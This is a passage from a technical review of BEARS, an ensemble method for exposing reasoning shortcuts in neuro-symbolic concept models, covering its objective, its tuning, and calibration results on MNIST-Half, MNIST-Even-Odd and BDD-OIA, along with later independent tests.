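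Multiplying the average concept probabilities does more damage in other tasks. Suppose an ensemble combines a correct driving model with one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. For an image of a red light with no pedestrian, each concept has an average probability of one half. Multiplying these averages gives "neither" a probability of one quarter, so the ensemble gives "go" a probability of one quarter, although both members give "stop" a probability of one. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues make the same point with two bits whose label is 1 when they differ. If one member reads the bits correctly and another flips both, multiplying the averages gives all four combinations equal probability, so both labels are equally probable.

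Marconato and colleagues use the first formula to compute the uncertainty of BEARS about colored shapes. Each member multiplies its probabilities for a shape and a color, and the ensemble averages the products. This doesn't require storing a probability for every concept vector, because each member can compute the probability of a label, or of any combination of concepts, and the ensemble can average the results. Separate averages are still the right way to measure uncertainty about a single digit. They cause errors only when someone multiplies them or feeds them into the rules.

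### Comparing two members without concept labels

When concept labels are missing, the survey recommends training several predictors to high label accuracy and checking whether their concepts match. A cross-table shows where and how two predictors disagree. It counts how often each combination of their most probable concept values occurs when both run on the same unlabeled images.

The table below compares the two MNIST-Half shortcuts. It counts the 14 digits in one copy of each ordered training pair.

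| | 4-1-2 outputs 0 | 4-1-2 outputs 1 | 4-1-2 outputs 2 | 4-1-2 outputs 3 | 4-1-2 outputs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-3 outputs 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-2-3 outputs 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-2-3 outputs 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-2-3 outputs 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3-2-3 outputs 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two members agree completely, all counts lie on the diagonal. If one swaps two values relative to the other, the counts for those values move to two mirrored cells off the diagonal, and each row and column still has only one filled cell. At least one member must then be wrong, but the table cannot show which.

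Several filled cells in one row or column are a sign that a model has merged different digits. In the row where shortcut 3-2-3 outputs 3, shortcut 4-1-2 outputs 2 for some images and 4 for others. If both models' outputs depend only on the true digit, these images must show at least two different digits, which shortcut 3-2-3 has merged. Similarly, the column where shortcut 4-1-2 outputs 1 shows that it also merges two digits. The table therefore reveals that both ensemble members are shortcuts, without any concept labels.

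With real networks, ordinary mistakes scatter small counts across the table, so only sizable cells are informative. A member might also split one concept by appearance, for example by reading a 4 with an open top differently from a 4 with a closed top. The other member's row for those images would then have two filled cells even though that member had merged no concepts. Looking at a few images from each cell can distinguish these cases.

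If both members merge the same concepts, no row or column is split, but values that never occur may still reveal the merging. The survey defines concept collapse as 1 minus the share of possible values that a model ever outputs. Each MNIST-Half shortcut uses four of the five digits, so its collapse is 0.2. The survey lists collapse among the measures that need concept labels, but anyone who knows that all five digits occur in the data can notice a missing value without labels.

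For yes-or-no concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", each row and column should represent a whole concept vector. Comparing only the two members' "red light" outputs would show that they disagree, but not that one member outputs "red light" where the other outputs "pedestrian". The whole table also distinguishes the two driving ensembles that had identical averages. On images with only a red light or only a pedestrian, the correct model and the swapped model fill two mirrored cells. The two merging models fill a single cell, since one always outputs "red light" and the other "pedestrian".

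Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, so the structure of the rules suggests which patterns to look for. When no rule connects two groups of concepts, members can swap concepts within one group and agree on the other. Modular arithmetic can allow a rotation, in which every value moves up by one and the highest becomes 0. In a cross-table, a rotation appears as a shifted diagonal.

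### When the models also learn their rules

So far the rules have been fixed, which gives the concept names a meaning, so a model that calls a red light "pedestrian" is wrong. Some models also learn their rules from data. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to these models. In a joint reasoning shortcut, the learned concepts and rules together give the correct labels even though one or both are wrong. According to the survey, such shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

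The concepts in these models start out without names, so some differences between ensemble members are harmless. Two members have learned the same concept if one uses its third output for images of a 2 and the other uses its seventh, with learned rules to match. If ten members each used a different output for the same digit, averaging their raw outputs would give an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, even though the members agreed completely.

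A cross-table can remove this artificial uncertainty. Before averaging, one finds the one-to-one matching of outputs that covers the most images, then renames one member's outputs to match and changes its rules to fit. Any disagreement that remains is more than a difference in names. Renaming cannot remove merged concepts. In the cross-table above, even the best one-to-one matching covers only 10 of the 14 digits.

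Aligning the models' concepts would be a mistake when the rules are fixed, because it would treat a swap of "red light" and "pedestrian" as a harmless renaming and hide the disagreement that the ensemble should reveal.

If ensemble members learn their own rules, they need to be compared on those rules as well as on their concepts. In the survey's example, the task is to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. Let the concept be 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even digit. Subtracting the second concept from the first gives the right label for every training pair, but it gives −1 for the missing combination, as the faulty model in the example does. An ensemble could agree perfectly on which digits are odd even if some members had learned this subtraction rule and others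 the correct one. Averaging their concept predictions would show no uncertainty, so a useful comparison must include the labels that members predict for combinations absent from training.

Bortolotti and colleagues studied joint shortcuts and found that existing methods often failed to recover the right concepts and rules, even with several mitigation strategies combined. For these shortcuts, the survey discusses concept supervision and training on several tasks at once, which help only partly. It reports no test of ensembles on these models, and according to the survey, it is not known whether stronger remedies exist.

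## How are ensemble members made to disagree about concepts?

An ensemble can reveal a reasoning shortcut only if its members learn different solutions. Random starting points don't guarantee this, so some methods add a reward for disagreement to the training objective. To reveal shortcuts, the reward has to apply to the concepts the members predict. BEARS trains the members one after another and rewards each new member for predicting different concepts from those predicted by earlier members.

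### Why random starts can lead to the same shortcut

The labels of MNIST-Half do not favor any of its three solutions. Let p₂(v) be the probability that the network reads an image of a 2 as the value v, and define p₃ and p₄ in the same way. The correct sums then have the probabilities

P(5 | 2+3) = Σ_v p₂(v) · p₃(5 − v)

P(6 | 2+4) = Σ_v p₂(v) · p₄(6 − v)

We can exchange the intended solution with the shortcut 3-2-3 by swapping p₂(2) with p₂(3), p₃(3) with p₃(2), and p₄(4) with p₄(3). This only reorders the terms of each sum, so if training still leads to one solution more often than another, the cause must be the network and its starting point.

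One likely cause is that gradient descent tends to find simple functions. The intended reading has to separate five digits, while each shortcut merges two of them and so has to separate only four. Marconato and colleagues report in their survey that models often learn shortcuts that merge concepts this way. This may be why DeepProbLog's five runs on MNIST-Half had the concept accuracy of a shortcut.

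Another cause is that some solutions have larger basins than others, so more random starts lead to them. If nine out of ten starting points lead to the same shortcut, five independent members will all learn it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Random starts work better when the solutions are equally simple. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* includes a task with two digit images, where the concepts are whether each digit is odd and the label is whether exactly one digit is odd. The shortcut calls every odd digit even and every even digit odd, so it separates the same two groups as the intended solution. Of 20 training runs, 11 learned the shortcut. On MNIST-Half, by contrast, a plain ensemble of five Logic Tensor Networks was roughly as overconfident about the digits as a single network, which suggests that its members had learned the same shortcut.

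### Disagreement in weights, labels or concepts

A diversity reward can encourage members to differ in their weights, their labels or their concepts. The repulsive ensembles of D'Angelo and Fortuin, in their basic form, push the weights apart. Marconato and colleagues object that this is inefficient for shortcuts, because very different weights can produce the same concepts. For example, their network for Kandinsky, a puzzle about colored shapes, has a hidden layer of 128 units. Reordering these units along with their connections gives 128! versions of the network that all compute the same function, so members could differ in their weights and still agree on every concept.

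Changing a small part of a network can also greatly change its concepts. In a driving network, for example, exchanging the output connections for "red light" and "pedestrian" swaps the two concepts on every image.

Comparing members' predicted labels avoids the problem that different weights can encode the same function, but it can't distinguish one reasoning shortcut from another. All solutions predict the same training labels, so a reward for label diversity can increase only if some member's label predictions get worse.

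| Two members | Difference in weights | Difference in labels | Difference in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solution, hidden units reordered | Large | None | None |
| Intended driving model and a copy with two outputs exchanged | Small | None | Large |
| Correct model and one that mislabels some images | Any | Some | Some |

Label diversity can help on unlabeled inputs that differ from the training data. For the pair 3+4, the three solutions of MNIST-Half predict the sums 7, 5 and 3, so rewarding ensemble members for predicting different labels on such pairs would separate these solutions. But someone has to collect these inputs, and for some shortcuts, such as swapping red lights and pedestrians, no such inputs exist.

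### The BEARS objective

BEARS builds on the fact that the entropy of an average equals the members' average entropy plus their average divergence from the average. Both parts become rewards during training, which proceeds as follows:

1. Train the first member to predict the labels.
2. Keep its parameters fixed and start a new member from a different random seed.
3. Train the new member, number t, to maximize the objective below.
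4. Add it to the ensemble and repeat until the ensemble has the planned size.
5. Average the members' predictions with equal weights.

For a training example with input x and label y, the objective for member t is

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ m_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

Here p_t without a label stands for the member's concept distribution p_t(C | x), and m_t is the average concept distribution of members 1 to t, including the one in training. Training maximizes the average of this quantity over all examples and requires no concept labels. The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards concepts that differ from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards the member's own uncertainty. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

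### How large the reward for disagreement can be

A KL divergence can normally grow without limit, but this one cannot exceed log t, because the new member is part of the average. Let r be the average of the t − 1 earlier members. Then

m_t(c) = (1/t) · p_t(c) + ((t − 1)/t) · r(c)

Inserting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(p_t ‖ m_t) = Σ_c p_t(c) · log [p_t(c) / m_t(c)]

= log t − Σ_c p_t(c) · log [1 + (t − 1) · r(c) / p_t(c)]

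The ratio r(c)/p_t(c) is never negative, so every logarithm in the last sum is at least zero and the divergence is at most log t. It reaches log t when the new member gives zero probability to every concept vector that has nonzero probability under at least one earlier member.

For the second member, t = 2 and r is the prediction of the first member. Suppose the first member assigns probability 1 to the digit 2 for an image.

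| Second member's reading | KL term | Own entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with certainty | log 2 − log 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3, one half each | log 2 − ½ log 3 ≈ 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 3 with certainty | log 2 − log 1 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |

The KL term rewards contradicting the first member much more than splitting the probability between both readings. The entropy term favors splitting. In this example, splitting gets the larger total reward once γ₂ exceeds about 0.79 times γ₁.

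The label term can prevent a member from splitting its probability between solutions. Suppose a member predicts each digit independently. If it gives both the 2 and the 3 an equal chance of being a 2 or a 3, it assigns the correct sum, 5, a probability of only one half. Such a member has to use a single solution to get the sums right.

The KL term also favors solutions that the ensemble does not yet contain. Suppose the first two members have learned the two shortcuts of MNIST-Half. On the pair 2+3, the KL term is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41, for a third member that copies either shortcut, and log 3, or 1.10, for one with the intended reading. Once the ensemble contains all three solutions, the KL term for a fourth member is 0.69 whichever one it copies.

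The limit of log t holds only if the average includes the new member. In slides for the 2024 conference where they presented BEARS, Marconato and colleagues average over only the earlier members. The reward for a certain reading then grows without limit as the earlier members' probability for it approaches zero.

### Sign errors in the preprint

Anyone who implements BEARS should take the signs from the objective above, because two other statements of the method in the preprint contradict it. The pseudocode adds γ₁ · KL and γ₂ · H to a loss that training minimizes, which would make the members more alike and more confident. The separate minimization formula has the right signs for both terms, but it uses the probability of the correct label instead of its negative logarithm, so minimizing it as printed would make correct labels less likely.

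A corrected loss, with the normalization that Marconato and colleagues describe, is

−log p_t(y | x) + (γ₁ / log t) · Σ_c p_t(c) · log [1 + (t − 1) · r(c) / p_t(c)] + γ₂ · [1 − H(p_t) / (k log 2)]

where k is the number of yes-or-no concepts. The sum divided by log t is 1 for a member that copies the earlier ones and 0 for one that fully contradicts them. For the first member log t is zero, so the KL term has to be left out.

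### Choosing γ₁ and γ₂

Marconato and colleagues found that both weights strongly affect the result. The members tended to converge on a single shortcut when the weights were much too small compared with the label loss, while large weights could make the members entirely different but fit the labels less well. They reported searching values from 0.1 to 10 for each weight, and the best values varied widely.

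| Task | Architecture | γ₁ | γ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition tasks | DeepProbLog | 0.8 | 0 |
| MNIST addition tasks | Semantic Loss | 5 | 0 |
| MNIST addition tasks | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.1 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | DeepProbLog | 0.01 | Not clearly stated |

The entropy term made almost no difference on MNIST-Half or MNIST-Even-Odd (a similar task with all ten digits), so Marconato and colleagues set γ₂ to 0 for both. On BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, the KL term alone did not explore the shortcuts well. For Kandinsky, the preprint mentions an "entropy penalization" of 0.2 to help convergence, but does not specify whether this is γ₂.

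With the values used for BDD-OIA, disagreement can add at most 0.1 to a member's objective, while the member's own entropy can add up to 1, since each reward is normalized to lie between 0 and 1. The ensemble's uncertainty on this task may therefore come more from members that are each unsure than from members that have learned different solutions. Reporting the two parts of the entropy separately would settle this.

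### Tuning without concept labels

Choosing the weights by concept accuracy or concept ECE would require the concept labels that BEARS is meant to avoid. Marconato and colleagues instead looked for settings with low label loss and high diversity on validation data. These goals conflict when the weights are large, so it helps to require a minimum label accuracy and maximize disagreement only among the settings that meet it.

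Each member should meet the requirement by itself, because the average can hide a member that doesn't. If four members give an image's correct label a probability of 1 and a fifth gives it 0, the average is still 0.8.

High entropy alone is not enough to select a setting. In the odd-or-even task, one single-model method produced a network that gave "odd" a probability of one half for every image. The network had maximum concept entropy and a concept ECE of only 0.016, as good as that of a model with well-placed uncertainty. Only its label accuracy, which was 50% and no better than guessing, revealed the failure.

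Another check uses concepts that the labels determine completely. In MNIST-Half, a sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, so all members should agree on images with that label. If disagreement on these images grows as γ₁ increases, the reward has become too strong. For tasks where this is harder to see by hand, the method of Takemura and colleagues can determine whether the rules and examples fix the meaning of every concept. If they do, the task could serve as a control, since good members should not disagree about its concepts.

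An ensemble whose members all learned one shortcut would also pass these checks, so the disagreement among the remaining settings still matters.

### Does forced diversity harm strong networks?

Results from ordinary ensembles are a reason to be cautious about rewarding disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with rewards or penalties for diversity in their label predictions. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

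This happens because large networks are often both confident and right. If every member gives the correct label a probability near 1, the ensemble can only become more diverse if at least one member becomes less confident or wrong. Abe and colleagues found that the added diversity was mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Small networks make more errors and are less certain, so they benefit more from making different mistakes.

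This argument does not apply to concepts that the labels leave ambiguous. An image has only one correct label, but several concept vectors may lead to it. For 2+3, one member can predict (2, 3) and another (3, 2), both with certainty and without losing label accuracy. If each member's concepts depend only on the true concepts and it predicts every training label correctly, each member has learned a solution, so any disagreement between them on the training data reflects a real ambiguity.

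The argument applies in full to concepts that the labels do determine. The KL term rewards disagreement on every image, including images of a 0, where any other reading makes the sum wrong. Whether this does harm depends on γ₁. Suppose all earlier members read such an image correctly, and the new member gives a probability of ε to a reading that leads to the wrong label. With the normalized KL term and γ₂ = 0, its objective changes by

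log(1 − ε) + γ₁ · {1 − (1 − ε) · log [1 + (t − 1)/(1 − ε)] / log t}

The first part is the loss in label likelihood and the second is the gain from disagreement. The total is negative for every positive ε if γ₁ is below about 3.3 for the second member, or about 2.0 for the fifth. DeepProbLog's value of 0.8 is well below both limits. The Semantic Loss's value of 5 is above them, but that method uses a separate network to predict the labels, so a misclassified digit need not produce a wrong sum. The limits are only a rough guide for real networks, where a change that affects one digit can change the predictions for others.

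*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) tests a variant of BEARS that pushes ensemble members too strongly to disagree. The variant measures each new member's divergence from the earlier members only, so the reward for disagreeing has no fixed limit. The experiment uses single digits from 0 to 5, with a label that identifies a 0 but does not distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another.

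| | γ₁ = 0.1, γ₂ = 0 | γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 99.7% | 67.8% |
| Concept ECE for the 0 | 0.007 | 0.656 |
| Concept ECE for the ambiguous digits | 0.102 | 0.185 |
| Entropy for the ambiguous digits | 0.91 | 1.65 |

The stronger setting worsened the results even for the one digit that the labels determine. Its entropy for the ambiguous digits is also too high. Three possible values give an entropy of at most log 3, or 1.10, so the ensemble must have given probability to values that the labels rule out. The ECE for the ambiguous digits also varied widely, from 0.097 to 0.314 across four ensembles.

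The missing limit may explain much of the damage. Suppose the earlier members assign a probability of 0.001 to a wrong reading of a 0, and a new member raises it to 0.5. This lowers the new member's label log-likelihood by 0.69. Its divergence from the earlier members is 2.76, so the reward is 1.38 when γ₁ is 0.5, twice that loss. When γ₁ is 0.1, the reward is only 0.28. If the average included the new member, as in the BEARS preprint, the fifth member's reward at γ₁ = 0.5 would be about 0.25. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong, unlimited reward, but weaker evidence against BEARS with the limit.

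In the original BEARS experiments, label accuracy on MNIST-Half did not fall, although DeepProbLog's label ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09. On BDD-OIA, the label F1 score, which reflects both missed labels and false alarms, fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The harm that Abe and colleagues describe can thus occur with concept diversity, but it is small when γ₁ and γ₂ are well chosen.

If the first member happens to learn the intended concepts, BEARS will still push the second toward a shortcut, and the average will be less accurate about the concepts than the first member was. This loss does not show up in label accuracy. The lower confidence is justified, because no one could tell from the labels that the first member was right.

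Recent research has produced few other ways to make ensemble members disagree. In the August 2026 version of the survey by Marconato and colleagues, the section on shortcut awareness includes only one ensemble method, BEARS. Most of the newer objectives train a single model to spread its probability over several interpretations of the concepts.

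## How much do ensembles improve concept confidence in experiments?

In the original 2024 experiments, BEARS cut the concept ECE on MNIST-Half nearly in half, while a plain deep ensemble lowered it only slightly. Concept accuracy did not improve. Researchers outside the original group have since found improvements on most of the tasks they tried, but BEARS made the results worse on a few. A lower ECE doesn't prove that an ensemble is uncertain about the right concepts, because a model that is equally uncertain about everything can also have a low ECE.

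### The 2024 experiments

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS with three predictors: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss (with a small extra network that predicts the labels from the concepts) and Logic Tensor Networks. They ran each predictor alone and then with each of five methods: BEARS, a plain deep ensemble, MC dropout, the Laplace approximation and a probabilistic concept bottleneck model (PCBM). A PCBM is a single network that outputs a bell curve for each concept instead of one score. The plain ensemble may differ slightly from the standard method, since the paper mentions a diversity term that does not depend on the rules. BEARS and the plain ensemble each had five members on the digit tasks and twenty on the driving task. All results are averages over five random seeds.

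The paper reports calibration for MNIST-Half, MNIST-Even-Odd and BDD-OIA. It uses a fourth task, Kandinsky, to test whether the ensemble's uncertainty helps to choose which concepts to label.

### MNIST-Half: lower confidence in the same wrong concepts

The table shows the results for DeepProbLog. "New pairs" are the pairs of digits that were absent from training.

| Method | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE | Concept ECE, new pairs | Label ECE | Label ECE, new pairs |
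|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| MC dropout | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Laplace | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| PCBM | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BEARS | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

BEARS lowered the model's confidence but did not correct its concepts, and the model's most probable reading was still wrong for nearly every 2, 3 and 4. Results were similar for the other two predictors. BEARS lowered the concept ECE from 0.71 to 0.38 with the Semantic Loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 with Logic Tensor Networks, while plain ensembles lowered it only to 0.64 and 0.69.

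The plain ensemble's results on new pairs also varied a lot between repetitions. With DeepProbLog, its concept ECE of 0.77 had a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for BEARS. One likely reason is that its members happened to learn different solutions in some repetitions but not in others.

BEARS made label calibration slightly worse, raising ECE from 0.02 to 0.09. The ensemble still got 99% of the training sums right, so the gap mostly reflects too little confidence. An exact mixture of solutions would give every correct training sum a probability of 1, so some members must have been less than certain of the correct sum.

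On new pairs, lower confidence in the labels is an improvement, because only 6% of the sums were right with or without BEARS. The Semantic Loss benefited less here. Its concept ECE fell from 0.88 to 0.37, but its label ECE fell only from 0.95 to 0.75. The extra network that predicts its labels does not have to follow the rules, so ensemble members can disagree about the digits and still give the same wrong sum.

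The ECE values for the single models look too high for the formula in the paper. A model that is certain of every digit and gets 43% right would have an ECE of 0.57, but the paper reports 0.69. On new pairs, accuracy was 0.39 and the reported ECE was 0.87. For that, DeepProbLog would have to be certain whenever it was wrong and only about one-third confident whenever it was right, which is implausible for a model that reads a 0 correctly and with low entropy. The code may compute ECE differently from the printed formula, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact values.

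### MNIST-Even-Odd: a case where plain ensembles help

MNIST-Even-Odd uses all ten digits, but the training data contain only eight combinations: 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9. If a network reads a 0 as t, the first four sums force it to read

- a 2 as 2 + t
- a 4 as 4 + t
- a 6 as 6 − t
- an 8 as 8 − t

All values must lie between 0 and 9, so t can be any whole number from 0 to 5. The odd digits also have six possible readings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 solutions, 35 of which are shortcuts. The BEARS paper reports 49 shortcuts, but 49 is the number of solutions when a digit may also be read as 10.

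| Predictor | Measure | Alone | Plain ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Label accuracy | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| | Concept ECE | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Semantic Loss | Label accuracy | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Concept ECE | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Label accuracy | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| | Concept ECE | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

With Logic Tensor Networks, a plain ensemble halved the concept ECE, although BEARS lowered it much further. This is the paper's best result for a plain ensemble, but it is weak evidence that random starts lead to different shortcuts. A single Logic Tensor Network got 30% of the labels wrong, so it had not learned a solution, and Marconato and colleagues describe its training as unstable. Some of the disagreement between members may therefore come from training runs that failed in different ways.

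DeepProbLog had the same problem on this task, with a label accuracy of 0.71. The Semantic Loss gives the cleanest comparison because its label predictions were almost perfect with every method. With the Semantic Loss, the plain ensemble lowered concept ECE by only 0.05, while BEARS lowered it by 0.48.

### BDD-OIA: calibration on driving scenes

BDD-OIA has about 16,000 training images and 4,500 test images from dashcams. Each image is labeled with one or more of four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right), which the rules derive from the 21 yes-or-no concepts. For example, a left turn requires a reason to turn, such as a free left lane, and no obstacle on that side. Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog here because it is the only one of the three predictors that guarantees that its labels follow the rules.

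| Method | Mean concept ECE | Concept F1 | Label F1 | Mean label ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| MC dropout | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Laplace | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| PCBM | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| BEARS | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

BEARS had the best calibration for both concepts and labels, though its label F1 fell by 0.02. Its concept F1 also rose, from 0.34 to 0.42. Combining different interpretations may not explain this gain, since the PCBM reached the same score with a single model.

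BEARS's mean concept ECE of 0.58 is still very poor, and worse than a model would get by ignoring the image and giving every yes-or-no concept a probability of one half. Such a model would have a mean ECE of at most 0.50, because its accuracy can't differ from one half by more than 0.50.

The paper also reports much lower values for three groups of concepts: 0.14 for those that affect moving forward and stopping, 0.10 for right turns and 0.02 for left turns. DeepProbLog alone had values of 0.75, 0.79 and 0.59. The three groups contain all 21 concepts, yet the BEARS values average only about 0.09, far below 0.58. Pooling the concepts in a group before calculating the ECE could explain the difference, because overconfidence in one concept can then cancel underconfidence in another. The mean over single concepts is safer to use because it avoids this cancellation.

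### Targeted doubt or general flattening?

An ensemble can lower its ECE by becoming less confident about everything. Suppose a model picks the same digits as DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half but gives each pick a probability of 0.43, whether the image shows a 0 or a 4. Its ECE is zero because its accuracy is also 0.43, but we can't tell from its confidence which digits are affected by shortcuts.

To check for this, Marconato and colleagues measured the uncertainty about each digit value v separately:

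H(v) = average over all images of [ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to v for an image. The measure is high if the model's predictions about whether an image shows v are often uncertain. The next table gives the formula's values for two ideal cases, computed from the digits in one copy of each ordered training pair.

| Digit value | Equal average of the three solutions | Every image spread evenly over five digits |
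|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The digit 1 has some uncertainty even though every solution reads images of a 1 correctly. One shortcut also reads a 3 as a 1, so the output "1" is not always reliable. This may be why the paper's main text omits 1 from its list of safe digits.

With all three predictors, BEARS had low entropy for the digit 0 and high entropy for the digits affected by shortcuts, which suggests that it lowers confidence selectively. The Laplace approximation often failed to keep the entropy of the 0 low, especially with the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. With Logic Tensor Networks, it lowered the concept ECE on MNIST-Half from 0.70 to 0.55 but raised the label ECE from 0.02 to 0.14, as would be expected if it made predictions less confident in general.

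The 0 alone is a weak control, and MNIST-Even-Odd has no control because shortcuts affect all ten of its digits. The single-digit task in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, where the labels determine only the 0, is a better test. The next table compares BEARS with a single model on that task.

| | Single model | BEARS, milder setting |
|---|---|---|
| ECE for the 0 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
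| ECE for the ambiguous digits | 0.588 | 0.102 |
| Entropy for the ambiguous digits | 0.05 | 0.91 |

If the five ambiguous digits are equally common, splitting probability evenly within each group that shares a label (1 and 2, or 3, 4 and 5) gives an average entropy of (2 · log 2 + 3 · log 3) / 5, or about 0.94. BEARS came close to this value while staying confident about the 0, but only with the milder diversity reward.

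The published figures for BDD-OIA are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because the ECE fell for all three groups of concepts and none is known to be free of shortcuts. The large entropy reward on this task also favors flattening. Entropies for concepts that the labels determine would help settle the question.

### Tests by other researchers

Marconato and colleagues write in their survey that BEARS improves shortcut awareness more than other Bayesian methods, but they cite only the 2024 paper as evidence. Later work from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) provides outside tests.

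Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, compared BEARS with three members to a single member, using ten seeds. Their tasks were:

- MNIST-Half
- MNIST-Add, which uses all ten digits and all their sums
- BDD-OIA-6c, a version of the driving data with six concepts and a stop-or-go label
- MNLogic, a logic puzzle in which the label depends on three bits

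| Task | Concept ECE, 1 member | Concept ECE, 3 members | Concept F1, 1 member | Concept F1, 3 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 0.233 | 0.118 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| MNIST-Add | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.240 |
| BDD-OIA-6c | 0.326 | 0.184 | 0.330 | 0.291 |
| MNLogic | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.728 | 0.521 |

On MNIST-Half, the ECE again fell by about half. The values are lower than those from 2024 because the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of the five possible digits. Misreading a digit makes two of these predictions wrong, a "no" for the true value and a "yes" for a false one. A fully confident shortcut misreads 8 of every 14 digits, so its ECE is 8/14 × 2/5 = 0.229, close to the 0.233 that Song and Hoehndorf measured for a single ensemble member.

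The MNLogic result is worse, but the ECE difference of 0.034 is small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.127 for one member. The fall in concept F1 is larger. A single model often learned good concepts on this task, and the diversity reward pushes later members away from them. The F1 scores may not describe the whole ensemble, though, because BEARS used one member's most probable concept vector at inference, according to the paper.

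Song and Hoehndorf also trained models on MNIST-Add with sums up to 8 and tested them on sums from 9 to 18. BEARS got none of the new sums right, and its concept ECE was 0.180, compared with 0.175 for an adapted DeepProbLog and 0.216 for another single-model method. The large gains on new pairs in MNIST-Half therefore do not extend to every change in the data.

In the second outside test, *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) trains networks with rules from an ontology, a formal description of classes and how they relate. In its digit experiments, the training data include properties such as "even" or "prime", and the network must learn which digit an image shows. In the second and third experiments, the data also include the relation between two digits, such as "the second is two higher than the first".

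Their other experiments use Pizzaïolo, a set of 4,800 synthetic pizza images:

- In task A, the training data name the pizza, and the network must learn its toppings. The test uses pizzas with new combinations of toppings.
- In task B, the data reveal only a broad class, such as "not vegetarian", which leaves three pizzas indistinguishable.
- In task C, the data reveal that a pizza is spicy, but not which of four toppings makes it so.

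Mashkova and colleagues used five members and five seeds.

| Task | ECE without BEARS | ECE with BEARS | Accuracy without BEARS | Accuracy with BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1: properties only | 0.106 | 0.039 | 48.1% | 50.1% |
| Digits 2: successive digits | 0.049 | 0.040 | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Digits 3: digits two apart | 0.011 | 0.056 | 96.1% | 89.2% |
| Pizza A: new combinations | 0.308 | 0.282 | 68.1% | 68.6% |
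| Pizza B: broad class | 0.155 | 0.123 | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| Pizza C: spicy toppings | 0.153 | 0.113 | 81.0% | 84.2% |

BEARS lowered the ECE on five of the six tasks, but only the first digit experiment shows a reduction as large as those from 2024. In a further comparison with 20 seeds, the accuracy gains on pizza tasks B and C were statistically significant.

According to Mashkova and colleagues, the rules and data already determine the digits in the third digit experiment, so no shortcut remains. BEARS nevertheless raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.056 and lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. They say the digits are also determined in the second experiment, where BEARS made little difference.

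These tests are independent of the group that developed BEARS but not of each other, because Robert Hoehndorf coauthored both papers. He also coauthored *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses BEARS as a baseline, on MNIST-Half, MNIST-Even-Odd and BDD-OIA, but it shares two authors with the BEARS paper.

None of the three KAUST papers includes a plain deep ensemble. They support the claim that BEARS usually improves on a single model, but only the 2024 paper provides evidence that it beats a plain ensemble.

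### Why the driving results are harder to interpret

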